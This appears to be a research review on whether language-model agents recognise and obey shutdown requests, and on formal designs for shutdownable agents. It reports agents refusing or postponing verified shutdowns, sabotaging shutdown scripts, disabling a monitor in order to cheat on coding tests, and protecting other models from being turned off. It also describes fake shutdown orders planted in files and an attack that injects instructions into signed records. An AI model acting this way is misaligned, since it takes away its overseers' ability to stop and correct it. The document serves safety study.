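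## Do language-model agents recognise a genuine shutdown request?

An agent built on a language model receives a stop order as text, in the same stream as files, web pages and program output, some of which may also contain orders. However carefully people word a stop order, the agent still has to work out whether it comes from somebody entitled to stop it.

These tests show how well current agents distinguish a real shutdown request from something that resembles one. An indifferent agent would also have to do this without too many misses or false alarms. The tests can't show whether indifference methods work, because the agents don't use them. The agents have no compensation term, and no designer has written a modelled shutdown event into them.

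An agent that keeps working after a shutdown request may not have noticed the request, or may have mistaken it for a fake or for part of its task. It may also have understood the request and put its task first. Better evidence that the request is real would help if the agent missed or misinterpreted it, but not if the agent is unwilling to stop.

### How ShutdownMod works

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recorded agent sessions into shutdown tests. Each test has three steps:

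1. Record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. Cut the recording at some point and give the model everything up to there, as if it were partway through the job.
3. Insert a shutdown request and record the model's reply.

The model's instructions identify a trusted operator by the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, a short code that is practically unique to that key. A control program signs each shutdown request, which includes a reminder that the model can check the signature. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a signature check. If it asks for a check, the control program reports the result and the model can reply again.

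A reply counts as non-compliant if the model postpones or refuses shutdown, or tries to continue the task. The control program blocks any further work, so the tests measure what a model tries to do, not whether a running process ends.

The researchers tested seven models on 150 tasks, 50 each from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent). They used six requests: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). They inserted each request at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

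With the signature check available, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

### Removing the signature check

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the check, using one insertion point per task and wording. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
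|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Without the check, non-compliance rose in every case except two. Grok 4.6 always stopped on SWE-bench, and DeepSeek V4 Pro complied slightly more often on Terminal-Bench.

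These figures overstate the change because the two sets of runs were scored differently. In runs without the check, every reply that doesn't register a stop counts as non-compliant, but in runs with it, an empty or garbled reply counts as no decision. If every failure to stop counts as non-compliant in both sets, compliance on Terminal-Bench rises from 6.1% to 23.0% for Fable 5, from 26.1% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 29.1% for Kimi. DeepSeek's compliance falls from 28.5% to 6.7%, perhaps because it handled the more complicated procedure badly.

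Even on this stricter count, most of the models stopped more often when they had a way to confirm the request. The tasks were the same, so this suggests that much of the non-compliance came from doubt about the request rather than a tendency to finish the task regardless. But the researchers removed the trusted operator, the signature, the check and the reminder all at once, so the check may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.6-Sol requested the check in only about 7% of the Terminal-Bench tests that offered it, yet it stopped more often in those tests than in the ones without it.

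The wording of the request also made a large difference to whether the models stopped. Without the check, they failed to stop after 20.6% of token-budget warnings on SWE-bench, but after only 0.9% of emergency halts from a human overseer. On that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every plain order to stop but ignored 38% of the budget warnings. Every budget warning ended with an order to cease all activity, but a model can easily read the first half as a deadline. Kimi replied to one, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

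### The same words in a file

To test for false alarms, Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's emergency halt in data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. The model should ignore these requests, since anybody who can edit a file could have written them. Each model was given 32 planted requests, with no signature check.

The researchers had used the same sentence as a genuine request in the other runs without the check, where they added it to the end of the terminal output. This makes it possible to compare how each model treated the same words in the two places:

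| Model | Stopped for the genuine request | Stopped for the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% (26 of 32) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% (15 of 32) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% (12 of 32) |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% (5 of 32) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% (5 of 32) |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% (1 of 32) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% (0 of 32) |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the source of a request miss fewer genuine shutdown requests only by accepting more planted ones. This is broadly right over all six wordings. Gemini rarely missed a genuine request but usually accepted a planted one, while Qwen never accepted a planted request and missed nearly half of the genuine ones.

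The trade-off looks much milder for this one wording. Fable 5, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped for nearly all the genuine requests and few of the planted ones, so they must have used something other than the words to tell them apart, probably the request's position. The numbers are small, though, and 20 of the 32 planted requests were in code files.

Where an instruction appears is only a rough guide to its authority, because a genuine order can also arrive in program output. Munirathinam (2026) tested a standard notice that a server can send to an agent working on it, in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* The agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and running processes. After their first or second command, they received a notice telling them to halt at the operator's request. In half the trials, the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, and in the other half it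 appeared as a message in the conversation.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned the halt every time the notice came as a message, but never when it was in the output. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials, and on average they ran about two and a half more commands, which was most of the remaining work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the notice in the output, mentioned the halt in 19 of 20 trials and stopped in 16.

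The OpenAI models therefore had two separate problems, one with noticing the shutdown notice and one with obeying it. When the notice was moved into the conversation, they noticed it but still didn't obey it. Munirathinam judged whether a model had noticed from its final reply, so a model could have seen the notice in the output without mentioning it. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so the distinction between noticing and obeying is more useful than the exact rates.

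The two studies score similar behaviour in opposite ways. An agent that ignores stop orders in tool output does well with ShutdownMod's planted requests and badly on Munirathinam's server. Both scores are valid because the tests were designed around different trigger events. A developer also has to choose a trigger event and tell the agent which channels can carry a real order.

### Reasons for carrying on

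Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the non-compliant replies from the main runs by the reason each one gave. The table shows the percentage of those replies in each category:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
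| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

A stated reason may not be the real cause of a model's behaviour, and about half the SWE-bench replies gave no reason. Still, a model that doubts that a shutdown request is genuine, or misreads it, has failed to recognise it, while a model that puts its task first is unwilling to comply.

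Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. Its non-compliance fell from 21.6% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9% in the last tenth, mainly because it questioned fewer requests. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose over the same range, from 1.6% to 6.1%. Across the models on that benchmark, claims that the work was nearly finished were more common when the request came later in the recording.

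The clearest evidence of unwillingness comes from replies in which the model checked the signature, found it valid and still didn't stop. These replies made up 60.8% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

These shares are easy to misread because the totals are small. On every source, fewer than one request in a hundred led to a refusal after a successful check. Some of these refusals may have been mistakes about the procedure. On SWE-chat, agents chose "postpone" in four fifths of the non-compliant replies after a successful check, and in many of the non-compliant replies to the plain order to stop, they chose "postpone" while accepting the order and asking for no extra time.

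Qwen failed to comply with 1.8% of the Terminal-Bench requests it had verified and 28.7% of the others. One would expect this difference if Qwen kept working mainly because it doubted the requests were genuine. However, Qwen decided when to run the check, and may have done so more often when it was already inclined to stop.

The models may also have behaved well because they could tell they were being tested. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher on the two benchmarks and 0.79 on SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave to a separate set of real-use transcripts. SWE-chat is probably the best guide to ordinary use, although these estimates don't show what the tested models had noticed.

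### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested how models handle a conflict between shutting down and finishing a task, in an experiment that Thorstad describes in detail. Thirteen models had to answer a series of maths questions, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

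OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction included an explanation that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

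*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models resisted shutdown more when researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user messages. This may be why Munirathinam's summary of the same study gives a maximum resistance rate of 97% even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

The models that disabled the shutdown script had noticed it. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade attributes their behaviour to a drive to complete their task. This leaves open whether they understood that the shutdown was meant to take priority over the task.

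Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined this question with a similar set of maths problems. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, and counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. The table shows how often it did so in 1,000 trials of each version:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
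|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The instructions had to explain how to comply because Gemini sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by running no command at all, which the strict standard counted as a failure to comply. The same clear instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the priority and the explanation together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

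Gemini's written reasoning contains more direct evidence of a recognition problem. In a third of its non-compliant trials without an advance instruction, the reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were far fewer non-compliant trials with an advance instruction to allow shutdown, but 89% of them included this doubt.

A commenter objected that the original instruction wasn't very ambiguous, since someone told to give up their pen during a maths quiz if anyone tries to take it wouldn't normally hide it. One of the investigators replied that the setting was more like an escape room, because the problems were trivially easy and the warning was dramatic. A player told that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the warning is part of the puzzle.

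Another commenter argued that clear instructions had outweighed the motive to avoid shutdown without removing it. On this view, a model can recognise that stopping will prevent it from finishing its task, but obey because it currently gives explicit instructions more weight. Nanda and Rajamanoharan's results fit this explanation and their own equally well. The two researchers also agree that resistance could return in a modified version of the test, and that a slight preference for self-preservation might remain.

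The experiments therefore give good evidence that models will interfere with a shutdown to finish a task when nobody has told them which matters more. They give weak evidence that models want to survive, since all three models in the DeepMind tests complied every time once the task was finished. Grok 4 provides the strongest evidence of a model being unwilling to shut down, because it kept resisting after an explanation that most readers would have accepted.

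### From a button to a request

Thorstad argues that Schlatter's results provide little evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. The results come from one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from Grok 4. Thorstad also takes the DeepMind results to suggest that models are less likely to resist when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

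ShutdownMod has since weakened the objection about a single task. It found non-compliance on tasks from three sources, though at much lower rates and, again, in work that threatened no catastrophe. It doesn't test whether an agent would act to prevent a shutdown request from being sent, which also matters for Thorstad's argument.

The evidence that giving a reason for shutdown increases compliance is weaker. Thorstad treats the warning about a replacement model as an explanation that removed the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda added it to instructions that had already brought compliance to 100%. In ShutdownMod, giving a reason sometimes reduced compliance. With the signature check available on Terminal-Bench, models failed to comply with 6.1% of requests that cited a production incident, compared with 1.7% of plain orders to stop. When models refused the incident requests, they usually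 called them suspicious. Requests that said the task had been cancelled also gave a reason, but they had the lowest non-compliance rate, 1.1%. A reason seems to increase compliance when it leaves no point in continuing, and to reduce it when it sounds like a trick.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown button with a "shutdown request", which makes this difficulty more prominent. The change is sensible because people will stop most language-model agents by typing or speaking. But a button usually has a fixed location and known wiring, while a request can use any words and arrive through any channel. Thorstad says that an agent should stop when requested in the relevant circumstances, but doesn't specify whose requests count. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing requests, arguing that an agent heading for catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

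Other recent studies mostly measure willingness to allow a shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports research from two Californian universities in which models used deception and sabotage to stop people from turning off other models. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) reports a study by Thilo Hagendorff's team in which 38% of AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown. An agent must notice a shutdown to sabotage it deliberately, so these failures need a different remedy from Qwen's suspicion of genuine orders.

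The simplest tests give the least evidence about a model's motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented scenarios, and notes that choosing "KEEP" doesn't show that the model aims to preserve itself.

### What a signature can prove

A signature gives an agent better evidence that a shutdown request is genuine than the request's wording or position does. In ShutdownMod, the control program signs the full text of the request, the task and the time with a private key the agent never sees. Someone who plants a fake request in a spreadsheet can't produce a matching signature without that key.

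The check can protect against planted requests only if the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 99.7% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench when the check was available, usually without using it. If it treated planted requests the same way, the check would do little to prevent false alarms. Biyani and colleagues didn't test this, because they planted requests only in the runs without the check. Every check that a model completed on the two benchmarks reported a valid signature, so those runs don't show how a model responds to a false one.

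A valid signature proves only who signed a message. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an attack in which a legitimate service signs a record containing an attacker's instructions. The signature check correctly accepted the record, and four models then tried to carry out the instructions in 62% to 100% of trials. An agent could similarly mistake a log entry for a shutdown order if a trusted logging service copied the words "cease all activity" from a customer's email and signed the log. To prevent this, the operator would need a key reserved for shutdown orders.

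The operator can also take the decision away from the model. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal has no effect until the surrounding program carries out its next command. Munirathinam wrote a program that scans everything an agent's tools return and ends the session when it finds the standard halt notice. In a test of six models, the program stopped all 120 sessions, while the models stopped by themselves in only 23% of comparable sessions. It stopped none of the 60 sessions without a notice, but none of those contained a forged notice either. A program that looks only for the notice would stop just as reliably for a forged one, so it would also need to check a signature.

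If a valid signature were the event that stops the agent, a supervisor who had lost the key and typed "stop" in an emergency would get no response. The operator could let the agent stop for unsigned requests too, but this would cause more false alarms. That would be reasonable for an agent that can halt safely at any moment and resume later, but risky for one that runs machinery and reads messages from strangers.

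## Can a design avoid naming the event?

An agent that has to judge whether a stop order is genuine will sometimes be wrong. Four designs try to spare the agent this judgement. One takes over its controls, one makes it neutral about how long it runs, one has it accept orders before they arrive, and one makes "off" a move in a game. All four still require somebody to identify something correctly.

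### Taking over the controls

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers operators who sometimes take control of a learning agent and make it follow a separate policy, such as parking. The agent's goal doesn't refer to a shutdown event. The danger is that the agent learns from the interruptions and starts to avoid them.

Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Many agents learn a number Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this number towards a target:

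Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in the next state

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action a′ that actually comes next

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the parcel robot can reach the loading bay by a short route past the supervisor's pillar or by a long route. If the robot drives on from the pillar, it delivers 10 parcels, and if it is parked there, it delivers none. The supervisor takes over and parks the robot on 40% of its visits to the pillar. The long route delivers 8 parcels. The discount factor γ is 1.

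With Q-learning, the robot values the short route at 10, because the update uses the best action at the pillar even when the supervisor imposes another. With Sarsa, it values the short route at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it takes the long route and avoids the supervisor. The remedy is to set a′ in Sarsa's update to the action the robot's own policy would have chosen, which returns the value to 10.

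*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment that fits this account. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to resist.

The training software still has to record which actions the operators imposed. If the supervisor grabs the wheels and the software records "drive on", even Q-learning will lower the value of driving on to 6. A power cut that the software doesn't record as an interruption has the same effect. The builders therefore have to make sure the software records interruptions correctly at every step from which the robot learns.

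Hudson objects that the method works only if the states leave out both the agent and the shutdown signals. If the robot's state includes whether its brake is on, even the best action is worth nothing while the brake is on, because the robot can't move. Q-learning therefore teaches the robot to avoid having the brake applied.

The method also works only if the robot doesn't predict its own behaviour. A robot that did would realise that the supervisor will overrule it on 40% of visits, and that disconnecting the override would raise its average from 6 parcels to 10. The simple Q-learner never makes this comparison, because it values the next state as if its own choice will take effect. If the robot could rewrite its code, it could also replace the learning rule.

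### Length in place of a button

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents not to care how long they run. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

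Outside training, almost every action leaves some chance of each length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will rank actions by a sum that ignores how likely each length is:

score = Σ (expected utility if the trajectory has length l), over all possible lengths l

Suppose the robot's shift can end at noon or at six. If it just works, it delivers 50 parcels by noon or 100 by six, for a score of 50 + 100 = 150. Parking a pallet in front of the button makes a noon shutdown less likely but loses five parcels either way, for a score of 45 + 95 = 140, so the robot leaves the button alone.

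The formula doesn't mention a button, but the trainers must decide what counts as shutdown before they can measure length. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that the agent still takes care of itself. Suppose a robot can wait and earn 3, or cross a busy road with an even chance of earning 4 or being hit and earning nothing. If only the signal counts as shutdown, crossing is worth 2 on average, so the robot waits. If being hit also counted, the robot would compare the 4 from crossing safely with the 3 from waiting, and it would cross.

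Under this definition, the event is again the received signal. A power cut sends no signal, so the robot still has a reason to prevent one. Thornley recommends several independent means of shutdown, in case the agent blocks one by accident. The trainers would have to count each of them as a shutdown signal.

Hudson objects that Thornley's agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose the parcel robot receives a stop signal but estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will keep running. It might start a job that is worth 50 parcels if it keeps running, instead of parking safely, which is worth only 1 if it shuts down.

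### When does a trajectory end if copies continue?

Thornley argues that exact copies of a neutral agent will be neutral too. To make capable copies that resist shutdown, the agent would probably need to train them, which is difficult and easier for people to notice than exact copying. This is a reason to expect the copies to allow their own shutdown, but it doesn't settle whether a trajectory has ended when the original stops and a copy keeps working.

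A design could end the trajectory when the original robot receives the signal. Suppose the robot can give up one delivery in the morning to build a drone that will deliver 30 parcels after a noon shutdown. In Thornley's examples, utility stops accumulating at shutdown, so the robot would gain nothing from those deliveries. But if the trainers' utility function counts every parcel that reaches a customer that day, the drone raises the total for a noon shutdown from 50 to 79, so the robot builds it even though it is neutral about the length of its trajectory.

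The trainers could instead end the trajectory when the last copy or subagent stops. The robot would then be neutral about when the whole fleet stops, but it would have a reason to protect individual drones. If the supervisor grounds one of three drones, the robot delivers fewer parcels in a trajectory of the same length. The trainers would also need a way to tell whether anything the robot started is still running.

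Even if the length of each run is measured perfectly, an agent still has a motive to choose which runs end early. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss determines how much money an agent can make at a later step. The agent can build a machine before the toss that resists shutdown only if the result is good, which raises its expected total in long runs from 2.5 to 3.3. Thornley expects the cost of such arrangements to deter most agents.

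### How the experiments measure length

In the training experiments, length is the number of time steps before a run ends. Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small grids. Each grid has a default number of steps and a "shutdown-delay button" that adds more. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button.

The training program counts the steps and pays the agent less for lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for a coin is:

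λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The program groups runs into a series, where i is the position of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose four steps in its first two runs. On the third run, collecting the best available coins earns 0.9 if the run lasts four steps and about 1.11 if it lasts eight. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in either case. Thornley and colleagues report that their agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to collect coins effectively, with only slightly more training than a conventional reward required.

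On a grid with one agent and one clock, it is clear when a run ends. But the run lasts longer if and only if the agent presses the delay button, so the results fit both an agent that is neutral about length and one that has only learned to press this kind of button half the time. A more capable agent could extend its run in other ways, such as by hiding a copy or talking to its supervisor. The trainers would have to include such cases and measure the length correctly in each.

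### Accepting an order before it arrives

Hudson's corrigibility transformation treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. It changes an existing goal in four steps:

1. Split each action into two versions, one that refuses any update sent while the agent is acting and one that accepts it. Refusing is free.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates.
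3. Pay that prediction as the reward for either version, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Pay the reward as soon as the agent chooses, before it acts, and make the agent care only about this immediate reward.

In symbols:

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

Take the parcel robot from the start, with a halted shift worth 10 and δ set to 1:

| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
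|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 100 | 82 | 100 | 101 |
| Park a pallet in front of the button | 95 | 86.5 | 95 | 96 |

Under the new goal, the robot just does its work and accepts updates. It has no reason to provoke a stop order, because it earns the bonus by agreeing to accept one, whether or not one comes.

The robot also never has to judge whether a message is genuine. It makes its decision as part of each action, and the update system applies any order that comes through a "designated channel". The designers must choose that channel, and the update system must recognise it every time. Hudson's main theorem still holds if the robot can observe only part of its surroundings, provided it can observe its own goal.

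Refusing must also prevent shutdown in training, because the robot has to learn what would happen if it refused. Suppose a separate wire cuts the power after every press, even when the robot refuses. The predicted values then fall to 82 for just working and 86.5 for parking the pallet, so the transformed robot parks it. The trainers therefore need an environment, perhaps a simulator, in which a refused order leaves the robot running.

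Hudson tested the transformation on the grid where standard training had led most agents to refuse shutdown. The grid also had a second shutdown tile outside the designated channel, with its own disabling button. Agents were meant to disable this second tile but accept shutdown from the designated one. Of 64 trained agents, 89% accepted shutdown through the designated channel when both tiles were active, and 92% did when the second tile was already disabled. These rates are close to the maximum, since the designated tile sent a signal only 90% of the time. In the experiment with ripe and unripe fruit, transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of goal updates, depending on the amount of fruit.

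The program that ran the grid determined which tile was designated. Hudson wants the agent to disable the other tile, which makes sense if a stranger controls it. But a supervisor who cuts the power in an emergency is also using an undesignated channel, so the robot would have the same reason to stop them.

In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and was supposed to shut them down if they planned to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of the cases where they could. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to do it. The rate fell to 1%, though they still cheated 92% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. Since the instructions named the monitor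 and the command that disabled it, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could identify a shutdown channel on its own.

Hudson criticises Holtman's balancing term and safe interruptibility for having trouble with agents that can represent themselves or their shutdown signals. Hudson's states, by contrast, include the agent's own goal, so the transformation can apply to an agent that knows people can change that goal. But the designers still have to label a channel by hand, as in Holtman's later design.

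Designers also have to decide which actions create new agents. Hudson extends the method by penalising any action that creates an agent that won't accept updates, but the proof assumes a known list of such actions. For now, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates. The parcel robot could avoid the listed actions and still create such an agent by programming a drone without training a network.

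### "Off" as a move in a game

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds shutdown into the rules of a game. An assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person replies ON or OFF.

The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The waiting term is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits and tells the truth, however much this hurts its performance on the task.

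The theorem assumes that the person replies either ON or OFF and that OFF leads to shutdown by the rules of the game, so the assistant doesn't need to recognise a shutdown command. The model doesn't include forged replies or silence after the assistant asks. If somebody shouts "stop" halfway through an approved delivery, the game can't register it until the assistant next asks for approval. The designers would need an interface that turns everything people might do into ON or OFF, perhaps by treating silence as OFF.

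Nayebi's definition of shutdown also has a gap. The shutdown states are all states that follow when the assistant switches itself off or a person replies OFF, and the switch counts as working if an OFF reply leads to one of them. Taken literally, this means every switch works. If somebody has cut the wire and the robot drives on after an OFF reply, it still counts as shut down because its state follows an OFF reply. The term for keeping the switch usable can't detect the cut wire unless the designers define "off" independently, for example as stopped motors and grounded drones.

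In the multi-round version, an OFF move ends the game permanently. The assistant creates subagents through an explicit "spawn" action, and they inherit the same five terms. This inheritance helps only if the designers recognise everything that should count as a subagent, and they might overlook a script that the assistant leaves running in the background.

Nayebi also considers what happens if the assistant learns the five terms imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable irreversible effect is at most:

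C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. The model error, ε_model, is the largest error in the learned utility over all possible histories. Suppose the weights are 12, 7, 6, 4 and 1, task utility ranges from −1 to 1, and the penalty for irreversible effects is either 0 or 1. C is then about 0.83. If the policy is perfect and the model error is at most 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.3%.

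But if the learned waiting term counts acting as waiting in just one possible history, the model error can reach 24. The bound is then far above 1 and guarantees nothing. Nayebi's summary describes the error as mean-squared, but the proof requires a limit on the worst-case error, so a low average error isn't enough.

For language models, Nayebi suggests basing the waiting term on the probability of the marker that ends a reply. That probability would be a poor guide to shutdown, because a chatbot can end its reply while a program it launched keeps running. It also wouldn't show whether the chatbot was waiting for approval or had switched itself off, and those two get opposite scores under the theorem.

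### Where the identification problem goes

None of the four designs removes the problem entirely. Safe interruptibility comes closest, because it takes the event out of the agent's goal, but the training software must still detect interruptions.

| Design | What somebody must identify | Who does it, and when | Where the problem moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Actions that the operators imposed | The builders of the training system, at every learning step | The training environment |
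| No preference about length | The end of each trajectory | The trainers, in every training run | The training environment, and the definition of the shutdown outcome if copies can continue |
| Corrigibility transformation | The designated channel, and actions that create new agents | The designers in advance, and the update system whenever an order arrives | The training environment, where refusing must really work |
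| Nayebi's framework | An OFF reply, and the states that count as off | The designers in advance, and the interface in every round | The definition of the shutdown outcome |
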